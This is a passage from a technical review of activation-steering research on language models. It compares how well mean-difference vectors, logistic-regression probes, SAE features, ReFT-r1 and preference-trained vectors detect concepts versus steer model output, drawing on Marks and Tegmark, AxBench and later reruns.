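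It is less clear how the two directions would have compared at equal length. If the effect grows in proportion to length, an equally long push along the probe direction would have had an effect of 0.13 / cos φ. Length would explain the whole gap only if cos φ were 0.17, an angle of 80°. Marks and Tegmark do not report the angle, but Sadeghi and Becker found cosines between 0.25 and 0.46 for a similar pair of directions in three newer models. With those values, the effect would rise from 0.13 to between 0.28 and 0.52, and length would account for roughly a quarter to three-fifths of the gap.

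Assuming that the effect grows in proportion to the length of the push may understate how much length matters. The effect is a difference between probabilities. If the model initially gives a high probability that a statement is false, this difference barely changes at first and then changes quickly as the push grows. A push two or three times as long could therefore have more than two or three times the effect.

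The rest of the gap could arise if the later layers respond only to the part of a push that lies along the mean difference. The probe's push is shorter by a factor of cos φ, and only a fraction cos φ of it lies along the mean difference, so its effect would be cos²φ times as large. The observed ratio of 0.17 would then require a cosine of 0.41, which is within the range that Sadeghi and Becker measured. The other three training sets would require cosines between about 0.5 and 0.7. This shows only that the explanation is plausible, because a single unknown angle can always be chosen to fit a single ratio.

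The scaling cannot explain the cases where logistic regression did better. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the logistic regression direction trained on statements about cities had an effect of 0.99 in making the model answer "FALSE" to true statements, against 0.89 for the mean difference, and the vector it added was not longer than the mean difference's. Marks and Tegmark did not measure how either vector affected the rest of the model's behaviour.

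### A direction from text that is merely likely

Marks and Tegmark ran a control to check that they had found truth and not just plausibility. They had LLaMA-13B write passages and end each one with either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. A direction that separates the two kinds of passage should track how probable the text is, since the passages are not factual claims.

Probes trained on this data classified truth poorly overall, and did worse than chance on some datasets. But the mean difference from the same data steered well. On the 13-billion-parameter model, it had an effect of 0.70 on false statements and 0.54 on true ones, while logistic regression had effects of only 0.05 and 0.08. The 0.70 is close to the 0.77 that the mean difference reached with statements about cities.

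Marks and Tegmark suggest that the test statements may be the cause. Among the Spanish translations, a statement's truth has a correlation of 0.95 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to it, so a push toward "likely" could work as a push toward "true". But they list the result among the questions they could not answer.

Steering on negated statements would distinguish the two explanations. In "The Spanish word 'carne' does not mean 'meat'", the likely ending makes the sentence false, and across the negated translations the correlation between truth and likelihood is −0.89. Steering with a truth direction should make the model label such a sentence "TRUE", but there is no obvious reason a likelihood direction would do so, because the sentence already has a likely ending. Marks and Tegmark built a set of negated statements but report steering only on statements without negation.

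True statements about cities also tend to be more probable (the correlation is 0.85), so their mean difference includes likelihood as well as truth. Some of the 0.77 may therefore come from likelihood. Pairing each statement with its negation in the training set weakens this link, because the correlation among the negated statements is −0.63. The mean difference from that paired set steered the smaller model even better, with scores of 0.85 and 0.97, so likelihood alone probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

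Accuracy also poorly predicted which of two mean differences would have the larger effect. Adding "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" ones made the probes more accurate on the Spanish translations. On the 13-billion-parameter model, however, it cut the effect of the mean difference on false statements from 0.71 to 0.26. The direction from likely text classified truth much less accurately but had more than twice the reduced effect.

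There may be no single "truth direction". The Harvard team trained a second probe at right angles to the first, and it still did better than chance. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) later reported in *From Directions to Cones* that cones of directions can flip a model's answers to factual statements in several model families.

### Pushes of equal length on another concept

The forum post *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset* (2023) avoids the problem of unequal lengths. It uses pairs of short scenarios in which one is more pleasant than the other. For example, forgetting your virus-proof mask on a visit to a pet store ranks above forgetting it on a visit to a nursing home. The post computes directions in Llama-2-7b-chat from about 6,850 pairs with seven methods, including logistic regression, the mean difference, a random direction and the hidden state for "Love" minus that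 for "Hate".

Logistic regression was the most accurate classifier on about 4,800 new pairs, at about 83%. The "Love" minus "Hate" direction reached about 78% without any training data, and even random directions reached around 60% in the later layers. At layer 15, most of the directions were close to one another, but the logistic-regression direction had low cosine similarity with all the others.

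To test steering, the researchers gave the model the first part of each of 500 scenarios and let it continue for 40 tokens, once with a push toward pleasantness and once with a push away from it. At a given layer, every method's push had the same length, half that of the mean difference. A separate classifier then scored how positive the two continuations were. Most directions worked, but logistic regression did significantly worse than the others in later layers. The pushes hardly changed the fluency of the text, except at the very first layer, where steering produced nonsense. Since the pushes were equally long and had little effect on fluency, logistic regression probably did worse because of its direction.

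In the third test, the researchers deleted the component of every hidden state along a given direction and trained a new classifier on what was left. When they deleted the logistic-regression direction, the new classifier could still tell pleasant scenarios from unpleasant ones with no noticeable loss of accuracy. Deleting the mean difference lowered accuracy about as much as LEACE did, a method designed to erase a concept from hidden states, but accuracy stayed somewhat above chance. It fell to chance only when the new classifier was trained on the same examples used to compute the direction, because the averages of the two halves of the data do not exactly match.

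The test doesn't show whether the model uses the deleted component, because the researchers measured the new classifier and not the model's output.

They suspect that logistic regression picks up spurious correlations, which help classify this dataset but have no effect on later layers. The tilt described in the previous section would produce the same pattern without any spurious correlation, so the three tests do not distinguish between the two explanations.

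### Humour, quality and other concepts

The Harvard team had found that a probe's accuracy was at least a useful guide to where to intervene, but these early tests covered only truth and pleasantness. In *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024) asked whether better detection leads to better steering more generally. They tested truthfulness, humour, creativity, quality and appropriateness on the base and chat-tuned versions of Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B.

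One early test compared logistic regression, the mean difference and principal component analysis (PCA), using 512 labelled conversations for each concept. PCA ignores the labels and finds the axis along which the differences between random pairs of examples vary most. Logistic regression was the best detector overall, and PCA was the weakest.

To steer, they added the direction at the layers where it classified best, trying 8, 16, 24 and all 32 layers, and rescaled the hidden state to its original length. They tried 31 strengths, both toward the concept and away from it. Their score, the perplexity-normalised effect size, divides the change in how often the concept appears by the damage to fluency. They measured the damage by the rise in perplexity, which grows as the model gives lower probability to a set of well-written replies. The score is the difference between the highest and lowest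 points of a curve fitted to the results, so a direction scores higher if it can both increase and decrease how often the concept appears.

The table shows each method's best score at any number of layers, averaged over the four models. The last column gives the number of models on which the mean difference beat logistic regression.

| Concept | Mean difference | Logistic regression | PCA | Mean difference ahead of logistic regression |
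|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 2 of 4 |
| Humour | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 3 of 4 |
| Quality | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 4 of 4 |
| Creativity | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 2 of 4 |
| Appropriateness | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 2 of 4 |
| Compliance | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 3 of 4 |

The mean difference beat logistic regression in 16 of the 24 combinations of model and concept. But on the chat version of Llama-2, logistic regression had the higher average, mostly because it scored 0.52 on compliance against 0.14 for the mean difference. On the base version of Mistral, the mean difference scored 0.90 on compliance and logistic regression scored 0.17.

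The two methods tied on truthfulness, the concept on which the earlier studies had found a gap. One reason may be that von Rütte and colleagues scaled every hidden state to length one and penalised large weights when training their probes. A classifier needs large weights to make confident predictions from such small inputs, so the penalty has a stronger effect and may have pulled the probe toward the mean difference. They do not report the angle between the two directions, so this is a guess. Their score also counts damage to fluency, which the comparison by Marks and Tegmark did not.

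Across all the probes, truthfulness was the only concept for which more accurate detection clearly went with better steering. For the other concepts, the relationship was very weak or absent. PCA is the clearest example, as it was a poor detector but gave the best average control over appropriateness and compliance.

The last two rows of the table come from the same directions. Von Rütte and colleagues labelled a reply appropriate if the model helped with a harmless request or refused a toxic one. Logistic regression detected this with about 90% accuracy in the later layers of the chat version of Llama-2. But steering along the appropriateness directions mostly made the model comply more or refuse more, whatever the request. With the PCA direction, the base version of Mistral went from complying with almost no requests to complying with 98% of them.

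Their dataset pairs every request with one reply that complies and one that refuses, and it has as many toxic requests as harmless ones, so half the replies in each class, appropriate and inappropriate, comply. Compliance should therefore cancel out of the difference between the class averages, yet steering along that difference changed compliance in most of the models. What the labels distinguish did not reliably predict the effect of steering.

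These scores are imprecise because they rest on replies to 64 prompts per setting, and the language model that judged the replies was right only 82% of the time about creativity and 89% about quality. Small differences, such as those for creativity and appropriateness, could easily be noise. The large differences for quality and compliance are less likely to be noise, but six behaviours on four closely related models are a narrow basis for a general rule. Wu and colleagues later built AxBench partly to test steering on a much wider range of concepts and on longer answers.

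## AxBench: ranking methods by detection and by steering

The early tests covered only a few behaviours. AxBench covers hundreds of concepts and includes six other ways of finding a direction besides the mean difference and the probe, which tied at detection but not at steering. Some of the six use no labels, and others train the vector on the model's own output. Wu and colleagues used Google's Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

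### The concepts and the training texts

The concepts come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that Google trained on Gemma-2. An SAE is a network that represents a hidden state as a few active features out of many thousands. Each feature has one direction for detecting it in a hidden state and another for writing it back. Nobody decides in advance what the features stand for. Language models wrote short descriptions of them based on texts where each feature was active, and the website Neuronpedia publishes these descriptions.

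AxBench uses these descriptions as its concepts. A typical one is "terms related to apple trees". Wu and colleagues worked at layers 10 and 20 of the smaller model's 26 layers, and at layers 20 and 31 of the larger model's 42. Each of these four layers has its own list of 500 concepts.

Each concept has 144 training texts, all written by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as answers to instructions. Half include the concept and half avoid it. For the first half, the prompt told the model to include elements related to the concept, if possible without copying words from the concept's description, even if the answer became less coherent.

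The two halves answer different instructions, so the mean difference also contains any difference between the two sets of instructions. Averaging over 72 instructions should make this part small.

### How AxBench scores a direction

In the detection test, a direction gives each token of a new text a score, and Wu and colleagues pool these into one score per text. (Their paper describes the pooling as the maximum in one place and the mean in another.) They then compute the AUROC for each of the 500 concepts and average the results.

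Some of the texts without the concept are deliberately hard to classify. To make them, GPT-4o-mini lists words related to the concept, keeps those with several meanings, and writes a text that uses one of them in a meaning unrelated to the concept. For the apple-tree concept, a hard negative could be a text about Apple's phones. A direction that responds only to the word "apple" would score it too high.

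For steering, the model answers open-ended instructions from a public set called AlpacaEval while the direction pushes its hidden states. GPT-4o-mini then rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it contains the concept, whether it relates to the instruction and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

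An answer rated 2 on everything scores 2, and one rated 1 on the concept and 2 on the others scores 1.5. If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0, even for a helpful and fluent answer that never addresses the concept. This makes the averages low. If every nonzero score were 1.5, the mean difference's average of 0.239 would imply that about one answer in six scored above zero, and the probe's average of 0.098 would imply about one in fifteen.

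The push itself is

h becomes h + f·m·w

where w is the direction with length one, m is the highest score that w reaches on texts with the concept, and f is a multiple that Wu and colleagues choose separately for each method and concept. They try a range of multiples on ten instructions per concept, pick the one with the best overall score on five of them, and report the score on the other five. A method therefore gets no credit for a strength that happened to suit the test instructions.

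GPT-4o-mini, the benchmark's judge, agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. Wu and colleagues had five people rate 30 steered answers each, and the ratings correlated at 0.57 between people and at 0.58 between people and GPT-4o-mini. A single rating is therefore not very reliable, but each average in the benchmark covers about 2,500 answers, so random errors should mostly cancel.

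### The two rankings side by side

The first number in each cell is the detection AUROC and the second is the steering score. SAE is the feature whose description supplied the concept, and SAE-A is the feature that classifies the training texts best. SSV stands for supervised steering vector and LAT for linear artificial tomography.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
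|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFT-r1 | 0.952 / 0.633 | 0.965 / 0.509 | 0.966 / 0.630 | 0.938 / 0.401 | 0.955 / 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.948 / 0.297 | 0.946 / 0.178 | 0.955 / 0.322 | 0.921 / 0.158 | 0.942 / 0.239 |
| Probe | 0.940 / 0.095 | 0.946 / 0.091 | 0.933 / 0.108 | 0.942 / 0.099 | 0.940 / 0.098 |
| SAE-A | 0.924 / 0.166 | 0.911 / 0.132 | 0.924 / 0.186 | 0.907 / 0.143 | 0.917 / 0.157 |
| SSV | 0.934 / 0.072 | 0.950 / 0.001 | 0.910 / 0.024 | 0.854 / 0.008 | 0.912 / 0.026 |
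| LAT | 0.742 / 0.117 | 0.809 / 0.130 | 0.572 / 0.127 | 0.725 / 0.134 | 0.712 / 0.127 |
| SAE | 0.735 / 0.177 | 0.755 / 0.151 | 0.631 / 0.191 | 0.659 / 0.140 | 0.695 / 0.165 |
| PCA | 0.714 / 0.107 | 0.712 / 0.083 | 0.559 / 0.128 | 0.622 / 0.104 | 0.652 / 0.105 |

Detection scores only weakly predict steering scores here. The rank correlation between the two averages, which Wu and colleagues do not report, is 0.45. A random ordering of eight methods would match the detection ranking at least that well more than one time in ten. Without ReFT-r1, which ranks first on both, the correlation falls to 0.18. In 9 of the 28 pairs of methods, the better detector steers worse. Four of these pairs involve the probe, which detects better than SAE-A, LAT, the plain SAE and PCA but steers worse than all of them.

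The probe also steers worse than the mean difference even where it detects better. At layer 31 of the larger model, the probe has an AUROC of 0.942 and a steering score of 0.099, compared with 0.921 and 0.158 for the mean difference. At layer 20 of the smaller model, the two have the same AUROC, but the mean difference scores about twice as high at steering.

Steering scores also depend on the layer. In the smaller model, the mean difference detects equally well at layers 10 and 20, but its steering score falls from 0.297 to 0.178, so detection scores would not help someone choose the layer that steers much better. The probe's steering score hardly changes with depth, and by layer 31 of the larger model, the mean difference's advantage over it has shrunk from a factor of about three to 1.6.

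### How the training objective shapes the vector

In AxBench, the mean difference and the probe are both computed from individual tokens, and each token gets the label of its text. Many tokens in a text about apple trees have nothing to do with apple trees. Suppose that, in texts about a concept, a share q of the tokens carries the concept and is shifted by a vector d, while the rest look like tokens from any other text. The mean difference is then q·d, which points the same way as d, and scaling it to length one removes the factor q.

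The probe is affected differently, because its training loss penalizes it for every "and" or "the" that carries the concept label but looks like a token from the other class. The two classes also no longer have the same covariance, because one of them now mixes two kinds of token. So the argument that logistic regression finds the covariance-adjusted direction no longer holds exactly, and the probe's direction depends on which tokens it can separate.

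Neither method runs the model's later layers during training, so neither gets any information about what the push will do. A supervised steering vector does. Training adds the vector w to the hidden states, lets the model process a text that contains the concept, and adjusts w to make that text more probable:

loss = −log p(answer with the concept, given the instruction and the push w)

Starting from w = 0, the first training step moves w along the average gradient of this log-probability with respect to the hidden states. That gradient corresponds to r, the weights that the later layers apply to the hidden state. This training should therefore find a good steering direction directly, and any ability to detect the concept is a by-product.

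In AxBench, the supervised steering vector detected concepts well, with an average AUROC of 0.912, but came last at steering, with a score of 0.026. Training sets both the vector's direction and its length, but the benchmark replaces the length with a multiple of the highest score along w. If the trained vector is nearly perpendicular to the hidden states, that score is small and the steering is weak. This may have contributed to the poor steering result, but a later evaluation of the same method at the same layer gave a very different score, so the settings probably matter more here than the training objective.

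ReFT-r1 (rank-1 representation fine-tuning), which Wu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, trains one vector for both tasks. Each token gets a detection score

aᵢ = ReLU(w·hᵢ)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Training then pushes the hidden states along w by the average of the k highest scores in the text and minimises

loss = −log p(answer, given the push) + λ × (sum of the other scores)

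The length of the push now depends on detection. If w scores zero on every token of a text about apple trees, the push has length zero and can't make the text more probable. To lower the loss, w has to score highly on at least a few tokens of the text and point in a direction that makes the later layers produce such text. The penalty λ holds down the scores of all the other tokens, so w doesn't respond to everything. Training on ordinary answers also discourages w from responding too broadly, because a push toward apple trees makes an ordinary answer less likely.

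ReFT-r1 had the highest average detection score and steered more than twice as well as the mean difference, so a direction that is good for detection can also be good for steering. This also limits how far the earlier results favour the mean difference, which steered better than the trained classifier but is far from the best single steering direction in these models. The probe and ReFT-r1 were both trained by gradient descent on the same number of texts, so the important difference between them is their training objective.

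PCA and LAT don't use labels to choose their direction. PCA takes the axis along which the hidden states of the concept texts vary most, and LAT does the same for differences between pairs of hidden states. The most variable axis often reflects something other than the concept, which explains their low AUROC. They still steer slightly better than the probe, but all three steering scores are so low that their order is weak evidence of which method steers better.

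### A better-detecting SAE feature that steers no better

The two SAE rows come closest to a controlled test of whether improving detection improves steering. Both methods use features from the same autoencoder and steer with the feature's decoder direction. They differ only in how Wu and colleagues pick the feature. The plain SAE method takes the feature whose Neuronpedia description became the concept, while SAE-A takes the feature with the highest AUROC on the 144 training texts.

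Picking SAE features by classification (SAE-A) raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157. SAE-A steered better at only one of the four layers, by 0.003.

The low detection score of the plain SAE shows that many descriptions fit their features poorly. A feature described as "terms related to apple trees" may respond to fruit in general or to a few particular phrases. SAE-A corrects such errors for detection, but the feature that responds most reliably to a concept may not make the model write about it. Each feature also has separate directions for reading and steering, and SAE-A selects features using the reading direction.

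Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underrated SAEs. They match features to concepts using Stack Exchange posts and the tags that users gave them, such as "baseball". A feature's match with a tag depends on how often the feature is active in posts with that tag. They discard features that have little effect on the model's output and keep the 50 best matches.

With features chosen and labelled this way, SAE steering scored close to AxBench's result for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the model's weights, but below prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing it for each concept, so strength is unlikely to explain the difference. A likelier reason is that the two evaluations set different tasks. In AxBench, the concept is fixed in advance and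 the method must find a feature that steers toward it. Jørgensen and Hansen search many features and tags for good matches, which leaves out every concept that no feature captures. Their result suggests that some SAE features steer well, but not that one can find such a feature for any given concept.

### Training on preferences

A language-modelling loss makes text about the concept more probable but doesn't compare it with the answer the model would otherwise give. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) train on that comparison in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*. Their method, RePS (reference-free preference steering), needs two answers to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. For the AxBench concepts, they generated an ordinary answer to each instruction that previously had only a concept answer, which gave 72 pairs per concept.

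With the push applied, training raises the difference

Δ⁺ = β × (average log-probability per token of the concept answer) − (average log-probability per token of the ordinary answer)

by minimising −log σ(Δ⁺), the same kind of penalty that a probe pays for a wrong classification. The weight β is the log-probability of the ordinary answer minus that of the concept answer in the unsteered model, and is never less than 1. If these log-probabilities are −60 and −90, β is 30. An answer that the model finds very unlikely thus gets a large weight.

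An earlier preference method, BiPO, measures each probability relative to the unsteered model, which keeps the steered model close to its usual behaviour. Wu, Yu and colleagues think this is wrong for concept steering, because a good steering vector has to take the model far from its usual behaviour. For example, the unsteered model is very unlikely to mention the Golden Gate Bridge in reply to a programming question.

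RePS includes another term for the opposite case. Here training removes the component of the hidden state along w wherever the score is positive,

h becomes h − ReLU(w·h)·w

When the component of the hidden state along the unit vector w is removed, the loss falls if the ordinary answer becomes more likely than the concept answer. Removing the component has this effect only if the model relies on it to write about the concept, whereas a probe can reach a high AUROC with a component that the later layers ignore.

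Across Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, RePS steered better than both the language-modelling loss and BiPO, whether the intervention was a single vector or one of two more flexible kinds. It narrowed the gap with prompting but did not close it. RePS training picks the steering strength at random from a set of values, so that the vector works at more than one strength. Wu, Yu and colleagues randomised the strengths in the same way when training with the language-modelling loss, so the randomisation doesn't explain the advantage of RePS.

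The preference-trained vectors reportedly detect concepts less well than vectors trained with the language-modelling loss. If so, the ranking again reverses between detection and steering, this time among vectors all trained on the model's output. This would make sense, because the RePS loss, unlike the ReFT-r1 penalty, does not require w to score low on texts without the concept.

### How much the detection scores mean

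A bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the words in a text and not their order or the model's hidden states, reaches an AUROC of 0.914 on AxBench's detection test. It scores higher than the supervised steering vector and close to SAE-A. Of every 1,000 pairs made up of one text with the concept and one without, it ranks 86 the wrong way round, compared with 58 for the mean difference, 60 for the probe and 45 for ReFT-r1.

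Most concepts can therefore be detected from the words of a text, even with the hard negatives. A direction in the hidden states can get most of its AUROC from traces of those words, and there is no particular reason that steering with it would make the model write about the concept. The best methods also have similar detection scores, only slightly above what counting words achieves, which makes the benchmark a weaker test of whether good detection leads to good steering. On a harder detection test, the methods might differ more, and their ranking might be closer to the one for steering. But the probe and the mean difference take the same detection test, so its weakness can't explain why their steering scores differ so much.

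Wu and colleagues chose training settings, such as the learning rate and the penalty on large weights, by detection AUROC. Choosing them for steering would probably have led to a stronger penalty, which would have moved the probe closer to the mean difference. AxBench therefore measures how well a probe steers when it has been tuned for detection, as probes reused for steering usually have been.

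### How the scaling of the push affects the comparison

AxBench measures steering strength in multiples of m, the highest score along the direction, and m differs between directions. In the two-dimensional example from earlier sections, if the highest score lies three standard deviations above the average of the true statements, m is 4.9 for the mean difference and 2.4 for the probe. Steering with the same multiple therefore moves activations about twice as far along the mean difference as along the probe.

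Searching over multiples corrects for this as long as the best multiple is within the range searched. The usual grid stops at 5, so if a probe's highest score is small, even five times that score may steer too weakly to reach the probe's best result.

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) later tested 23 methods at layer 20 of both Gemma-2 models, with steering multiples from 0.2 to 5. On the larger model, the best multiple was 5 for the probe, the highest value tested, and 1.2 for the mean difference. On the smaller model, the best multiples were 3 and 0.8. The probe might have scored higher on the larger model with a larger multiple, so its disadvantage there may be smaller than measured.

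### Prompting as a yardstick

Asking for the concept in the prompt beat every direction at steering in AxBench. Prompting averaged 0.894, compared with 0.543 for ReFT-r1, and scored about 1.07 on the larger model. Fine-tuning the model's weights or hidden states came next. The abstract of the paper's July 2025 version, by Wu and colleagues, gives the same order.

Jørgensen and Hansen object that the comparison with prompting can seem unfair, since the developers trained these models to follow instructions. But prompting is still useful for judging which direction steers best, because it shows what the models can do. When prompted, they work the concept into fluent and relevant answers much more often than when steered with any direction. The low scores of the mean difference and the probe therefore don't come from impossible concepts or an unreasonable judge.

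The March 2025 preprint gives inconsistent figures for how often each method outscored the SAE on the same concept. The text gives 88.0% for ReFT-r1 and 61.6% for the mean difference, while the table gives 81.8% and 58.7%. With either set of figures, ReFT-r1 ranks higher, and the mean difference outscores the SAE on most concepts but fails to do so on roughly two in five.

### A rerun with new data in 2026

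Yang and colleagues changed AxBench's procedure by using DeepSeek-V3.2 to write new training texts. The answers with and without the concept now responded to the same instructions, unlike in AxBench. They also used one steering strength per method for all concepts and chose it on the evaluation prompts, which somewhat inflates every method's score. They kept the judge, the ratings and the harmonic mean the same.

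The table gives the gain in overall score over the unsteered model, for 50 concepts and 20 English instructions per concept. The multiples for RePS are on a different scale. The last row is a mean difference computed after shuffling the labels.

| Method | 2B, best multiple | 2B, gain | 9B, best multiple | 9B, gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | – | 0.844 | – | 1.028 |
| RePS | 14 | 0.633 | 12 | 0.879 |
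| ReFT-r1 | 1.0 | 0.449 | 1.6 | 0.576 |
| SSV | 2.0 | 0.359 | 3.0 | 0.057 |
| Mean difference | 0.8 | 0.219 | 1.2 | 0.346 |
| Probe | 3.0 | 0.086 | 5.0 | 0.212 |
| PCA | 0.8 | 0.082 | 5.0 | 0.096 |
| SAE | 1.8 | 0.074 | 3.0 | 0.079 |
| SAE-A | 1.8 | 0.059 | 3.0 | 0.068 |
| LAT | 0.8 | 0.053 | 5.0 | 0.106 |
| Shuffled labels | 1.0 | −0.006 | 1.4 | 0.027 |

The main AxBench results hold up. The mean difference again steers better than the probe on both models, ReFT-r1 steers better than either, and SAE-A again gains nothing over the plain SAE. But the probe, which ranked below both SAE methods, LAT and PCA in AxBench, now ranks above all four, clearly so on the larger model. The mean difference outscores the probe by a factor of 2.6 on the smaller model and 1.6 on the larger one, compared with 2.0 and 3.0 at the same layer in AxBench.

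The supervised steering vector's results depended heavily on the setup. In AxBench, it scored 0.001 at layer 20 of the smaller model. Here, at the same layer, it gained 0.359 and beat the mean difference, but it gained only 0.057 on the larger model. Its objective can evidently produce a useful vector, but it does not do so reliably.

The gap between the probe and the mean difference narrows further on the larger model when the instructions are in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish and the training texts are still in English. The mean difference's gain falls from 0.346 to 0.305, and the probe's rises from 0.212 to 0.260. On the smaller model, both gains fall by more than half, and the mean difference remains three times as effective as the probe. With only 24 training texts per concept instead of 144, the mean difference gains 0.209 on the larger model and the probe gains 0.142, while on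 the smaller model neither does noticeably better than shuffled labels.

Yang and colleagues also measured side effects that AxBench leaves out, including changes in general knowledge, mathematics, social bias and the refusal of harmful requests. Any method of steering hidden states that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also did more damage on average. This held for more than 99.8% of a million random weightings of the eleven measures. Methods that learn their intervention generally did less damage for the same effect than methods that compute a direction from the data, such as the mean difference.

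The separate ratings also show that steering with the probe direction raises the concept rating less than steering with the mean difference, but lowers relevance and fluency less too. On the larger model, the probe raised the concept rating by 0.234 and lowered the relevance and fluency ratings by a total of 0.308. The mean difference raised the concept rating by 0.457 and lowered the other two by a total of 0.517. For each point gained on the concept, the probe therefore lost 1.3 points on relevance and fluency, and the mean difference lost 1.1. On the smaller model, the probe lost 2.1 points and the mean difference 1.7.

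By this measure the mean difference still leads, but only by 16% on the larger model and 28% on the smaller one, far less than the overall scores suggest. The calculation is rough because it compares a strong push along one direction with a weaker push along the other. Damage usually grows faster than the effect as a push gets stronger, so the mean difference would probably lose less per point if its push were weakened to match the probe's. A fairer comparison would use Yang and colleagues' curves, which plot each method's side effects against its concept rating at every strength they tried.

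## From probe to mean difference at an equal side effect

One steering direction can look better than another just because it disturbs the model more. In the Harvard team's test, the mean difference steered better than the probe but also had a much larger side effect. Scaling both steering vectors to the same length does not solve the problem, because two changes of the same length can affect the output very differently.

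Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, explain this with an approximation for small pushes. Let v be a direction of length one, c the length of the push, κ the side effect (the KL divergence on neutral text) and s a measure of the target behaviour, such as the log-odds of a truthful answer. Then:

κ ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

change in s ≈ c (v·∇s)

F is the Fisher information matrix, which records how strongly a push in each direction changes the next-token probabilities, and ∇s is the direction in which s rises fastest. Solving the first line for c and inserting it into the second gives:

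change in s ≈ √(2κ) × (v·∇s) / √(vᵀFv)

Suppose one direction has v·∇s = 1 and vᵀFv = 4, and another has 0.6 and 0.25. At equal length, the first has the larger effect, 1 against 0.6. At an equal side effect, the effect is proportional to v·∇s/√(vᵀFv), which is 1/2 = 0.5 for the first and 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for the second, so the second has 2.4 times the effect.

The KL divergence also directly measures how much each push disturbs the model, which was an assumption in the earlier argument for the mean difference.

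### The directions between the two ends

Sadeghi and Becker compare directions in this way, and they test a whole series of them instead of only a probe and the mean difference. Each direction in the series has the regularised form from the section on classifiers, scaled to length one:

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Σ_W is the within-class covariance. The formula divides the mean difference's component along each principal axis of Σ_W by the variance on that axis plus λ, so the direction moves from the probe toward the mean difference as λ grows.

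λ is measured in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension. Raw values of λ would not be comparable between models, since τ is about 0.01 in LLaMA and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma.

Three axes with variances of almost zero, τ and 100τ illustrate the unit. At λ = τ, the formula divides the mean difference along these axes by about τ, 2τ and 101τ, so the noisiest axis gets about 1% of the weight of the quietest. At λ = 100τ, the divisors are about 100τ, 101τ and 200τ, so the two quieter axes get almost equal weight and the noisiest gets about half as much. A direction with λ near 100τ is therefore the mean difference with only its noisiest components reduced.

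The series contains the directions for 13 values of λ, from 0.001τ to 1,000τ, plus the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker computed all of them directly from the formula. They did not train logistic-regression probes, so their results apply to such probes only to the extent that the probes resemble a member of the series.

### Reading and steering along the series

Sadeghi and Becker study LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, each at one layer a little before the middle. They use TruthfulQA questions followed by true or false answers for truthfulness, and 2,000 Yelp reviews, half of them positive, for sentiment. They compute the directions from half of each dataset and test them on the rest.

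To test reading, they score the hidden state at the last token of each text and compute the AUROC. To test steering, they add a multiple of the direction from the last token of a prompt onward. The effect on truthfulness is the change in the log-likelihood margin between the correct answer and the most likely wrong answer. For sentiment, the prompt is the first 24 words of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and the effect is the change in the log-odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones.

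They push along each direction at six strengths, measure the side effect on 200 Wikipedia sentences, and interpolate to find each direction's steering effect at the same side effect. They set that level to the side effect of pushing along the mean difference by a tenth of the hidden state's length, or a hundredth for Gemma.

The budget is a KL divergence of 0.0013 to 0.0028 nats (units based on natural logarithms). The Harvard team's best push along the mean difference produced a divergence about a hundred times as large, though on a different model and different text, so the comparison here covers only gentle pushes. At this budget, the mean difference shifted the truthfulness margin by 0.33 to 0.60 nats, which multiplies the odds of the correct answer against the most likely wrong answer by 1.4 to 1.8. A shift of this size often doesn't change which answer the model prefers.

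The next table lists the values of λ whose results are within one standard error of the best, for reading and steering separately. The last two columns give steering effects as a multiple of the mean difference's effect. For the final column, Sadeghi and Becker picked the best λ on one half of the test data and measured its effect on the other half.

| Concept | Model | Best λ for reading | Best λ for steering | Effect at λ = τ | Effect at the chosen λ |
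|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA | τ–3τ | 316τ | 0.21 | 1.01 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | τ | 100τ–316τ | 0.25 | 1.10 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.3τ–τ | 32τ | 0.64 | 1.07 |
| Sentiment | LLaMA | 3τ | 32τ | 0.76 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 0.79 | 1.56 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | τ | 10τ–32τ | 1.00 | 1.27 |

Reading is best near λ = τ, where the AUROC is 0.96 to 0.98. The AUROC falls to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering is best at λ between 10τ and 316τ. In all six cases, the best steering direction is closer to the mean difference than the best reading direction is.

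For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ has only 21 to 64% of the mean difference's effect. No direction steers clearly better than the mean difference. The largest gain, 9.6% in Qwen, is just below the 10% threshold that Sadeghi and Becker set in advance. For sentiment, the best probe steers about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction gains another 27 to 56%.

AxBench found that the mean difference and the probe tied at detection, but here the mean difference classifies much worse than the best probe. The most extreme case is Gemma, where the mean difference has an AUROC of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, yet steering along it works.

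### Other layers, budgets and ways of pushing

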